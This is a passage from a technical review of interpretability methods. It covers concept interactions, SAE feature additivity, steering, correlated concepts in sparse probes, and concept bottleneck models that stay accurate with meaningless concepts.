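Every row adds up to 6. The SHAP interaction values include −1 for each concept, although no concept ever lowers this filter's output. Only the last row, the Möbius transform, shows the rule directly. It gives each group of concepts the part of the output that its smaller subgroups don't account for. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that this full account is unique once the starting point is fixed, and that the other methods differ in how they redistribute its terms. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on what the explanation is for.

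Lundberg and colleagues defended the equal split with a survey. They showed 34 people a decision tree in which fever and cough together raised the risk of a disease to 80, from an average of 20, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. An equal split was the most popular answer. This shows that the split is plausible, but it doesn't show that the split is faithful. The tree gives a risk close to 0 unless both symptoms are present, but someone who sees +30 for each symptom might expect a risk of 50 without the cough.

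### Early evidence on order and neighbors

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, showed how an interaction can make a feature's contribution change sign. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. To explain its prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class, they used Break Down, a method that adds features in one fixed order. When ticket class came before age, second class lowered the boy's chance of survival by 7 percentage points and his age raised it by 81. When age came first, his age raised his chance by 27 points and second class raised it by 48. SHAP, which averages over all orders, gave second class +24 points, and this average doesn't show that the sign depends on the order.

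Gosiewska and Biecek searched for interactions in 5,600 explanations, covering 28 datasets and four types of model. The paper's text reports interactions in about 71% of the explanations, but the counts in its tables add up to 2,036, or 36%. For random forests, the share was 51%. The search also flagged 205 of the 1,400 explanations of models that were additive by construction, which Gosiewska and Biecek attribute to correlations in the data. Interactions were common in these models, but the exact rate is unreliable, and the features were columns of tabular data, not concepts.

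Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, applied the idea to concepts in photographs. They point out that a guitar's strings identify it only together with its body, since a violin has strings too. Their method, CONE-SHAP, cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. It approximates each segment's Shapley value using only the segments that touch it or belong to the same concept, then scores each concept by averaging its segments' values.

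Considering neighbors improved the ranking somewhat. On 20 ImageNet classes, removing the five top-ranked concepts reduced a classifier's accuracy to 4.7%, compared with 8.4% for a ranking based on deleting segments one at a time. Showing the classifier only the top five gave 67.8% accuracy, compared with 61.4%. The explanation still has one number per concept, though, so a user may learn that the strings matter but not that they matter only alongside the body.

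### The same model on two scales

Whether concepts interact also depends on the scale of the output, because contributions that add up in logits don't add up in probabilities. For example, the original filter has a constant of −2 and weights of +3 for insult and +4 for threat. If each score is either 0 or 1, an insult always adds 3 to the logit, but it raises the probability by about 0.61 when there is no threat and by about 0.11 when there is one.

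| Message | Logit | Probability of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 |
| Insult only | +1 | 0.73 |
| Threat only | +2 | 0.88 |
| Both | +5 | 0.99 |

In logits, the difference of differences is 5 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 0. In probabilities, it is 0.99 − 0.73 − 0.88 + 0.12 = −0.50. Either concept alone is usually enough to block the message, so the second one can add little probability.

The choice of scale may account for some of the interactions that Gosiewska and Biecek found in additive models. These models were boosted trees with one split each, whose outputs are normally summed in logits for classification. An explanation in probabilities, like the one for the Titanic passenger, would show interactions between the trees even if the data had no correlations.

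Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. In the quoted-insult filter, three of the four messages have the same output and the fourth has a higher one. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs keeps this pattern, so the difference of differences stays negative.

Effects on prediction error may also fail to add. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split the contributions of SAE features, the directions that an SAE learns, into a part along one dominant direction of the activations and a part at right angles to it. In the language model Pythia-6.9B, removing the two parts separately had effects of 0.69 and 1.55 on cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, summed over 50 features. Removing both parts of each feature together had a total effect of 1.99, less than the 2.23 that addition predicts. The paper notes that the effects need not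 add because cross-entropy is nonlinear. The model's remaining layers are also nonlinear, so the gap alone doesn't show where the interaction arises.

### Interactions measured inside language models

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the separate effects of SAE features predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed random subsets, keeping each feature with probability one half. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, and ran the remaining layers. They then measured a logit or a difference between logits, such as the model's preference for the correct form of a verb.

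The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the output's variance that an additive formula fails to explain. The formula was fitted to 256 subsets and tested on 128 others. For the quoted-insult filter with evenly mixed messages, the residual would be one third.

| Change to the model | Output | Unexplained by addition |
|---|---|---|
| Removing features, main late layers | Logits | 1.5–8.2% |
| Removing features, earliest layers tested | Logits | 11–32% |
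| Adding 16 steering directions | Accuracy | 64% |

The first two rows give the range of medians across models and tasks. Addition works well near the end of the network partly because less nonlinear computation remains. The trend has exceptions. For a copying task in Llama-3.1 8B, the unexplained share rose from 20% at the earliest layer tested to 26% at the latest.

The SAE's directions also matter. As a control, Ma and colleagues rewrote the same 16 contributions in random directions that spanned the same space, keeping their total the same. The residual was smaller with the SAE's directions in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 2.2% with the SAE's directions and 12.0% with the random ones.

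These results support additive accounts of late activations, but only for one prompt at a time. Ma and colleagues fitted a new formula to each prompt, so a feature's coefficient could differ between prompts. Because everything outside the 16 features stayed fixed, the residual excludes any interaction between those features and the rest of the activation. Removing only half of each contribution usually made the residual smaller, so a formula that works for small changes may fail for large ones.

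Addition works much less well for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions, each for a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and adding a term for every pair of directions reduced this to 39%. This is strong evidence against predicting the joint effect from separate effects in this setting. However, unlike the other experiments, this one adds directions, spreads them over many layers, and measures accuracy, which changes only when the model's top answer does. The result doesn't show which of these differences explains the poorer fit.

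A small average residual can also hide a strong interaction within a particular group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied the attention heads that help GPT-2 small, an early language model, finish a sentence with the right person's name. (Attention heads move information between tokens.) Some of these heads are backups that take over when the primary ones fail. Removing eleven primary and backup heads one at a time lowered the model's preference for the right name by a total of 0.67, while removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30. For random sets of the same size, the effects were roughly additive. Testing components one by one therefore underestimates the importance of those that can replace each other.

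Steering along several directions at once changes the activations more than steering along one, so a fair comparison needs changes of matched size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered a language model along three related features about the philosophy of mind. Under a looser comparison, only joint steering appeared to introduce the topic. When the sizes of the changes were matched, steering along a single feature introduced it in 25 of 45 control outputs, and joint steering was 1.6 times as effective. However, joint steering damaged every completion, so even this smaller advantage was measured on damaged text.

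Input words provide clearer examples of interactions, though words are not concepts in the sense used here. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) discusses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, but the positive sentiment comes from their combination. SPEX masks many sets of words, records the model's outputs, and searches for a small number of interactions that reproduce them. On long inputs, it reproduced the outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods with one score per word or sentence. It can handle about 1,000 input features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. *ProxySPEX* (2025) takes the same approach with fewer runs of the model.

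In one test, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle. SPEX relies on only a few interactions being important, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail otherwise.

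### Heads with pairs, curves and rules

A CBM can include interactions in its head. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, use a formula called a 2-additive Choquet integral, which combines concept scores u between 0 and 1:

output = Σ aⱼuⱼ + Σ bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + Σ cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)

The second and third sums run over pairs of concepts. The minimum acts as a soft "and", because it is high only when both scores are high, and the maximum acts as a soft "or". The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so raising a score can never lower the output. The formula therefore can't represent a quotation that cancels an insult unless the concept list includes "not a quotation". With that concept included, min(I, 1 − Q) is 1 only for an unquoted insult.

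The model applies one layer of these formulas to turn concepts into eight intermediate scores, and another to turn those into class scores. On each of four image datasets, its accuracy ranked first or second among the compact models tested. The other models lack pair terms but also differ in other ways, so the ranking doesn't isolate the benefit of interactions.

Kazmierczak and colleagues summarize each intermediate score with Shapley values, which give a concept its own weight aⱼ plus half the weight of every pair it belongs to. This summary loses the distinction the formula was designed to make, because a pure "and", a pure "or" and a plain average of two concepts all give each concept a Shapley value of 0.5. To tell them apart, a reader has to look at the pair weights.

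Bénard and colleagues train gradient-boosted trees on CLIP's concept scores, with each new decision tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They then split the trained model into functional ANOVA terms. The method allows interactions between concepts, but in the experiments they excluded interactions and limited each class to an average of 3, 5 or 10 concepts. The resulting model adds together a separate curve for each concept, so a concept's contribution doesn't have to be a fixed weight times its score. The curves typically rise or fall sharply around a threshold and are flat elsewhere.

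| Concepts per class | ImageNet, linear | ImageNet, curves | Birds, linear | Birds, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.5% | 55.4% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| 5 | 41.2% | 60.5% | 44.1% | 40.4% |
| 10 | 62.1% | 66.9% | 64.5% | 62.6% |

With three concepts per class on ImageNet, curves doubled the linear head's accuracy, but the advantage shrank as the number of concepts grew. On the bird photographs, which include only about 30 images per species, the linear head was better with five or ten concepts. Another test used both kinds of head to imitate an object detector for overhead images. With three concepts, the linear head explained 21–41% of the variance in the detector's logits, and the curves explained 63–68%. A poor fit from a weighted sum therefore doesn't prove that concepts interact, because the effects of individual concepts may be nonlinear.

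When concepts interact, Bénard and colleagues suggest adding a concept for the combination. With "quoted insult" as a third concept, the filter becomes 2 × insult − 2 × quoted insult, an exact weighted sum again. This works only if the model can score the new concept reliably. If the list lacks such a concept and the head is linear, training may make the existing scores encode the interaction, a form of leakage.

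A prediction can also be expressed as a rule called a prime implicant, which is a minimal set of concepts whose scores guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other concepts take. For one overhead image of a highway, four of the seven concepts in the highway score, including lane markings and on-ramps, were enough to guarantee the prediction. The rule is shorter than the list of contributions, but it explains only why the model predicted the class, not how the concepts affect the size of the score.

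### What a pair term costs the reader

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts. The 112 bird attributes in the original CBM form 6,216 pairs for each species. For 16 SAE features, the additive formula has 17 coefficients, including the constant, and adding all pairs raises this to 137.

In the feature-removal experiments of Ma and colleagues, those 120 extra coefficients raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996. This improvement adds little for a reader who only wants to know which subsets have the largest effect. The extra coefficients help more in predicting whether a removal will raise or lower the output. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, including pairs reduced the average rate of wrong directions from 9.0% to 5.1%. For steering, pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779, a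 large gain, but the formula still ranks many steering combinations in the wrong order.

Few people could read 137 coefficients for a single prompt, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that working through interactions by hand is slow. A practical compromise is to list the main effects with the few largest interactions and report how much variance remains unexplained. Including an interaction can also shorten the account. Two terms, 2I − 2IQ, describe the quoted-insult filter exactly, whereas the best additive fit uses three terms and is wrong on all four messages.

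## Correlated concepts and the choice a sparse probe makes

When concepts are correlated, very different weights can give nearly the same totals, so the weights of a sparse probe can't be read as a ranking of what matters, though people often read them that way. Suppose researchers want to predict how strongly the forum filter favors blocking a message, using one score for insult and one for profanity. They rescale both scores and the filter's output to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two scores have a correlation of 0.98. Insult has a correlation of 0.80 with the output, and profanity 0.79.

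| Weighting | Insult | Profanity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.65 | 0.15 | 64.1% |
| Insult only | 0.80 | 0 | 64.0% |
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 63.8% |
| Profanity only | 0 | 0.79 | 62.4% |

If the researchers accept any fit within one percentage point of the best, the weight of insult can be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.15 and the weight of profanity anywhere from −0.35 to 0.65, so the data don't show whether profanity counts for or against blocking. The data constrain the sum of the two weights much more tightly, to between 0.70 and 0.90.

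### Which concept an L1 penalty keeps

Suppose the researchers fit the weights by minimizing half the mean squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength λ. As they lower λ from a high value, the first concept to get a nonzero weight is the one with the highest correlation with the output. Here that is insult, with a weight of 0.80 − λ. Profanity stays at zero as long as its covariance with the remaining error is no larger than λ:

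0.79 − 0.98 × (0.80 − λ) ≤ λ

This holds for any λ of at least 0.30, so a difference of 0.01 between two correlations removes profanity from the explanation. With a few hundred messages, sampling error can reverse that difference, and the same penalty would then keep only profanity.

The choice is less arbitrary when one score is noisier, but it can still be wrong. Suppose the filter reacts only to insults, which have a correlation of 0.9 with profanity. A word list detects profanity perfectly, while the noisy insult score has a correlation of only 0.8 with true insults. Profanity then predicts the output better than the insult score does, so a probe limited to one concept selects profanity, even if more messages are collected.

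### Large weights on variables without a signal

A concept can also get a large weight without predicting anything by itself. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two measurements of brain activity:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second measurement contains no signal, but it has as large a weight as the first because it cancels the noise. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

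Similarly, in the forum filter, if the insult score also rises whenever a message is in capital letters, a probe can correct for this with a negative weight on a "capitals" score. A moderator might then wrongly conclude that writing in capitals makes a message more acceptable.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different averages on x₁ and the same average on x₂, and the noise in the two measurements is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂, the suppressor, twice the weight of x₁. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone, and 0.92 for their weighted sum.

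### Extraction weights and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights that extract a signal from the activation pattern, which shows how strongly each variable reflects that signal. For a single output ŝ = w·x, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables. Each entry of a is therefore a variable's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance.

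In the first example, if the signal and the noise are independent with variances 1 and 4, then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying Σ by the weights gives 5 − 4 = 1 for x₁ and 4 − 4 = 0 for x₂. The output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ contains the signal.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors. The weights of a classifier without a penalty correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and a squared penalty to 0.76, while the converted patterns reached at least 0.96. Sparse weights don't imply a sparse pattern, because a few sensors may be enough to extract a signal that is present in many.

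All four weightings in the table give totals whose covariance with the insult score and with the profanity score is between 0.77 and 0.80. Converting the weights into this pattern of covariances therefore brings back the concept that the penalty removed, but the pattern can't show which concept the filter reacts to. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that when two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one also highlights sensors that belong to the other.

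### Redundancy and synergy

Correlated concepts are redundant when they provide the same information. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) contrasts this with synergy, in which two concepts together provide information that neither provides alone. Its functional ANOVA starts from the average output given each of two concepts separately. The interaction between them is called synergistic if its term covaries positively with the output, and redundant if it covaries negatively.

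In their Gaussian example, the output is f = x + xy, where x and y are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The covariances with the output are 1 + 2ρ² for the main effect of x, 3ρ² for the main effect of y, and 1 − 4ρ² for the interaction. They add up to the output's variance, 2 + ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Main effect of x | Main effect of y | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
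| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.62 | 2.43 | −2.24 |

The formula contains the product xy in every row, but the measured interaction falls to zero and then becomes negative. At high correlations, x reveals much about y, so the two main effects count the shared information twice and the interaction term has to subtract the excess. The sign of the interaction shows only whether redundancy or synergy is larger, so y can still be useful when the sign is negative. Adding y and the interaction to a model that already has x raises the explained variance by 1 − ρ², or 0.19 when ρ is 0.9.

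Even a plain sum has an interaction under this definition. For f = x + y, the interaction term is −ρ(x + y), which is zero only when the variables are uncorrelated. This supports Gosiewska and Biecek's suspicion that correlations caused some of the interactions they detected in additive models. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values, which split this term equally, can't distinguish redundancy from synergy.

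Real data often contain both redundancy and synergy. Enouen and Liu predicted which tree species covers a plot of land. They give altitude and soil type as an example of redundancy, because some soils occur only at certain altitudes. An additive model was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a model with interactions. An additive model can represent redundant effects, so the gap is probably due to synergy among some of the inputs.

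### When a model learns one concept for two

In a CBM, correlations affect the scores as well as the weights. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained concept predictors on generated images of 3D shapes and controlled how often two shapes appeared together. They then tested them on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

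One series paired a torus (a ring) with an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. When the two shapes always occurred together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. With a cube and a sphere, accuracy fell for both, to 66.1% for the cube and 78.4% for the sphere. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem, because it has the same correlations as the training data.

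Heidemann and colleagues found signs of the same problem in bird photographs. When two attributes were strongly correlated, predictions were less accurate on images with only one of them. When they erased the bird's bill from one photograph, the model still confidently predicted the bill's attributes. Accuracy improved when training gave more weight to images with only one concept of a correlated pair. For the icosphere, at a correlation of 0.94, it rose from 71.9% to 80.6%.

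Later work supports these findings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) shows mathematically that if red and circular usually occur together in fruit, a predictor for "circular fruit" can have a low error while responding only to "red fruit". *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) addresses a similar entanglement between concept directions fitted to already trained models. It adds a penalty that pushes the directions towards right angles to each other, which made it easier to add or remove one concept at a time by steering.

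### Stability across seeds, samples and sparsity

In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the important concepts vary between similarly accurate CBMs. They trained ten models from different random seeds and kept those within about 1.5 percentage points of the best one in both label and concept accuracy. They then listed each model's ten most important concepts, ranked by SHAP, and counted the distinct concepts across the lists, which would be ten if the lists were identical.

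| Training | Animals | Birds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | 43 | 51 | 36 |
| Trained to differ | 59 | 63 | 57 |

For the second row, Feng and colleagues trained ten models together and rewarded them for giving different concept scores to the same image. These models recognized beavers in different ways. One relied mostly on the absence of traits such as stripes and flying, while another used chewing teeth and small size as positive evidence. A third relied partly on "jungle", which the researchers consider spurious. The models differed in their concept predictors as well as their heads, so non-unique weights explain only part of the variation.

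Dictionaries learned by SAEs vary too. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues raised the number of concepts an SAE could activate at once from 8 to 16 or 32 and compared the resulting dictionaries. The average stability score was 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at a late one. They cite a score of about 0.5 from other work that changed only the random seed, though on different models and data. According to *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025), the most heavily used concepts were almost identical across five seeds, so the overall score may understate the stability of the concepts that matter most.

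The selected concepts can vary even when the dictionary is fixed. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) used the same dictionary throughout and retrained only the part that selects concepts for a prediction. The importance rankings had a correlation of 0.87 across five seeds, but the selected concepts still varied because only a limited number could be chosen. A small change in rank can remove a concept near the cutoff from the explanation.

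Stability is also limited evidence that a concept's name describes it correctly. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined SAE features in a model that predicts protein structures. The correlation between how consistently features recurred across seeds and how well they matched known biological concepts was 0.51 overall, but only 0.09 to 0.19 within a single type of concept. Instability may be more informative. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared many features across seeds, while those trained on a version with random weights shared few. It also warns that features can have plausible explanations even if they don't recur.

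### Resampling, groups and near-equal models

Resampling shows whether a selection depends on the particular data. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses it to check the concept names given to neurons. The method samples the original dataset with replacement many times, names the neuron using each sample, and reports how often each name comes up. It can also produce a set of candidate names that contains the desired one with a guaranteed probability.

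Researchers can refit a sparse probe on resampled data in the same way. Suppose 100 refits keep insult 60 times and profanity 40 times, but never both. Each concept looks unreliable, although every refit includes one of them. Researchers should therefore also count how often at least one member of a correlated group is selected. Resampling can't detect an error that recurs in every sample. In the simulations by Haufe and colleagues, the misleading weights on sensors with no signal were highly stable. Similarly, a profanity score that is selected because it is less noisy would also be selected in most refits.

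Reporting a group avoids the arbitrary choice between its members. In the table for insult and profanity, the weights add up to 0.79 or 0.80 in every row, so "insult or profanity: 0.80" is much more stable than either weight. It shows that the pair helps predict the output, but not which member does. Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, offer a way to find such groups. For each pair of features, they split each feature's SHAP contributions into shares for synergy with, redundancy with and independence from the other. In their artificial test, two identical features were 100% redundant with each other. Real concepts overlap less cleanly, so deciding which ones to group still takes judgment.

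A more complete option is to report the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. If the combined weight of insult and profanity is positive in every model in the set, its sign doesn't depend on which of them training happened to produce. Researchers can calculate the whole range for two weights, but neural networks have far too many near-equal versions to list. The ten models from Feng and colleagues can therefore prove that some similarly accurate models disagree, but not that all of them agree. Feng and colleagues also warn that developers could pick whichever model gives the most convenient explanation, so they recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting all the models.

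### The probe's arithmetic and the model's reliance

The insult-only weights are completely faithful to the probe's own arithmetic, because changing the profanity score doesn't change the probe's total. The suppressor's weight is faithful in the same way, since raising x₂ by one lowers the output by one. In a CBM with a linear head, this arithmetic is also the last step of the model's decision. A near-equal CBM with different weights shows what training could have produced, but it doesn't describe how the existing model decides.

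A probe fitted to another model's outputs is different, because it could have any of the weights in the table whether the filter reacts to insults, profanity or both. Resampling, grouping and listing near-equal probes all use the same correlated messages, so they can't show which of these the filter reacts to. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) found that switching off concepts discovered in the language models BERT and T5 often barely changed the models' predictions. The paper compares such concepts to ice cream sales, which don't cause sunburn but rise with it because both increase in hot weather.

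To find out what the filter relies on, researchers need messages that contain one concept without the other, such as an insult in polite language or a friendly message with a swear word. Deleting one concept from a message may not be enough. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that if a question no longer mentions a person's race, a language model may still infer it from the person's name. Replacing the stated race with another makes this less likely, because the model can use the new stated race instead of inferring one.

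## Linear concept layers that are accurate with meaningless concepts

When two concepts are correlated, a probe can put its weight on either one. The choice of concepts is far less constrained in many CBMs, where researchers can replace the whole list with random words and lose little accuracy. This happens when the concept layer and the head are both linear, a common design for CBMs built on a pretrained network.

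### Two matrices that multiply into one

Such a CBM starts from the features z, which are the last activations of the pretrained network (the backbone). A matrix W_c with one row per concept turns the features into concept scores. The head multiplies the scores by a second matrix, W_F, with one row per class, and adds a constant b for each class:

output = W_F (W_c z) + b = (W_F W_c) z + b

The product W_F W_c is a single matrix, so the model computes exactly what an ordinary linear classifier on the features could compute.

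Suppose the forum filter's backbone has two features, and 3z₁ − 2z₂ is the best total for deciding what to block. A researcher defines two concepts with arbitrary names, "pizza" = z₁ + z₂ and "Tuesday" = z₁ − z₂. The head can then use weights of 0.5 and 2.5:

0.5 × pizza + 2.5 × Tuesday = 3z₁ − 2z₂

The filter makes the same decisions as before, and its moderators now read that a message was blocked mostly for its Tuesday score.

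### How many random directions are enough

The trick needs enough concepts. With "pizza" alone, no weight gives 3z₁ − 2z₂. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculated how much a layer of random concepts loses. They assume that z has d features with a positive definite covariance matrix, which means that the features vary in every direction. Each entry of W_c is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the k concepts are random directions. The head then gets the best possible weights for imitating a given linear classifier w·z + b. The expected squared error, averaged over inputs and random draws, is

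E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which equals the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most.

The proof treats the head as trying to copy the vector w. A weighted sum of k scores can copy only the part of w that lies in the space spanned by the k random directions. Because these directions are equally likely to point anywhere in the feature space, the head misses, on average, a fraction (d − k)/d of the squared length of w. Multiplying the missing squared length by λ_max gives the largest error it could cause. Once k reaches d, the random directions span the whole space and the head can recover every feature exactly.

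Suppose the two features in the two-feature filter are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The squared length of w is 3² + 2² = 13, so the theorem gives an expected error of at most 6.5 for one random concept. The best weight is 0.5 for "pizza" alone and 2.5 for "Tuesday" alone, with errors of 12.5 and 0.5 respectively. These errors average 6.5, and using both concepts together reduces the error to zero.

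For 512 uncorrelated features of equal variance, 128 random concepts would miss 75% of the variance in the classifier's output, and 384 would miss 25%. Accuracy can recover with fewer concepts, because it depends only on which class scores highest. Real features also tend to vary mostly in a few directions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* proves that if the activations lie in a subspace of m dimensions, m random directions are enough to recover them exactly, however many features the backbone has. The proof still holds if each score passes through an invertible function such as tanh, but the head must then invert that function, which a linear head can't do.

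### Random strings and Roman law

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) reported this effect before a theorem explained it. On bird photographs, 512 concepts made of one to five random English words gave the same accuracy as 512 descriptions written by GPT-3. With 64 concepts, the accuracy of the random words dropped sharply.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, went further and used concepts that no photograph could show. One list contained 2,500 random strings, such as "gsankm", and another contained terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio". SAIL, a model that compares images with text as CLIP does, scored each image against each concept. They trained a linear concept layer on a ResNet-50 backbone to predict these scores, and then a linear head to predict the class. With either list,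 the models were more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

They conclude that the concept layer in such models is redundant, but that depends on the number of concepts. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, fewer than the 2,500 random strings or the 4,751 concepts that GPT-3 wrote for these classes. With 50 concepts, the product W_F W_c could no longer equal every possible matrix, so the concept layer would restrict the model even if its concepts were meaningless.

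Their remedy is to split the concept layer in two and put a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between the halves. Accuracy then depended on the choice of concepts. On ImageNet100, it was about 25 points lower with random strings than with GPT-3's concepts, and it varied more over ten training runs. The ReLU also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 88.0% to 82.3%. Tapli and colleagues raised it to 85.6% by also training the head to imitate a linear classifier that works directly on the features and was 91.3% accurate.

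With random strings as concepts, accuracy drops 25 points from about 85% to roughly 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. The algebra suggests why. The ReLU sits inside the concept layer, so the linear second half of that layer and the head still multiply into one matrix, which now acts on the units after the ReLU instead of on the backbone's features. Those units were trained to predict how well each image matches strings like "gsankm". SAIL computes these matches from the content of the image, so they carry information about the class. The larger drop shows that less of this information survives, which makes accuracy a somewhat better test of the concepts, but high accuracy still doesn't show that a model uses its concepts as named. Tapli and colleagues say that models trained by imitation still need checking for leakage.

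### An entropy test for concept lists

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to reject a bad list before training anything. They standardize the image–text scores, keep the 100 highest for each image, and convert them into shares p that add up to 1, using the softmax function. The entropy of the shares is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

H has its maximum of ln 100 = 4.605 when all 100 concepts match the image equally well, and is lower when a few match much better than the rest. The table gives the averages with SAIL. Places365 is a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

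| Concept list | ImageNet100 | Birds | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

An entropy of H corresponds to e^H equally strong concepts. On ImageNet100, the entropies correspond to 39 concepts for the relevant list, 90 for Roman law and 96 for random strings. Averaging the scores over each class before computing the entropy gives the same ranking of the lists.

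The gap depends heavily on SAIL. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* repeats the test with three other image–text models. With CLIP, the relevant list and the Roman law list are practically tied on ImageNet100, at 4.479 and 4.480, and on the bird photographs the Roman law list gets the better score, 4.422 compared with 4.456 for the birds' own attributes. The supplement describes the separation as clear throughout, but these results don't support that.

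The evidence that the measure can filter out meaningless concepts is also weak. Tapli and colleagues added random words to the bird attributes until the random words made up a quarter of the list, then removed the concepts whose removal lowered the entropy most. Random words made up 17.9% of the concepts removed this way, compared with 13.7% of those removed at random. Random removal should give about 25%, so even the guided method removed fewer random words than chance would predict.

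### A limit of five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues leave the concept layer linear and restrict the head instead. Their Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero entries in W_F) / (number of classes)

To reach a chosen NEC, they train the head with an elastic net penalty, pick the strength that comes closest, and set the smallest remaining weights to zero.

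The limit makes random concepts less useful because they help mainly in large numbers. Hundreds of random directions can be combined into whatever direction separates one bird species from the others. With only five, the head needs directions that already point roughly the right way. A "red head" score does for a red-headed species, but a random direction rarely does. Five random directions fixed in advance would miss 99% of the variance in the 512-feature example above. The head can do better by choosing its five from a longer list, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

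The table compares accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random layers are untrained and have 512 to 4,096 directions. The label-free CBM takes its concept scores from CLIP, and VLG-CBM takes its concept labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Images | Backbone | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
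|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Under the limit, the trained layers are more accurate than the random one in most rows. But in the last row, random directions are well ahead of the label-free CBM and only seven points behind VLG-CBM. The ResNet-18 in that row had already learned to classify these birds, so its features probably separate the species so well that almost any direction is informative. A limit of five therefore doesn't separate trained layers from random ones equally well for every backbone.

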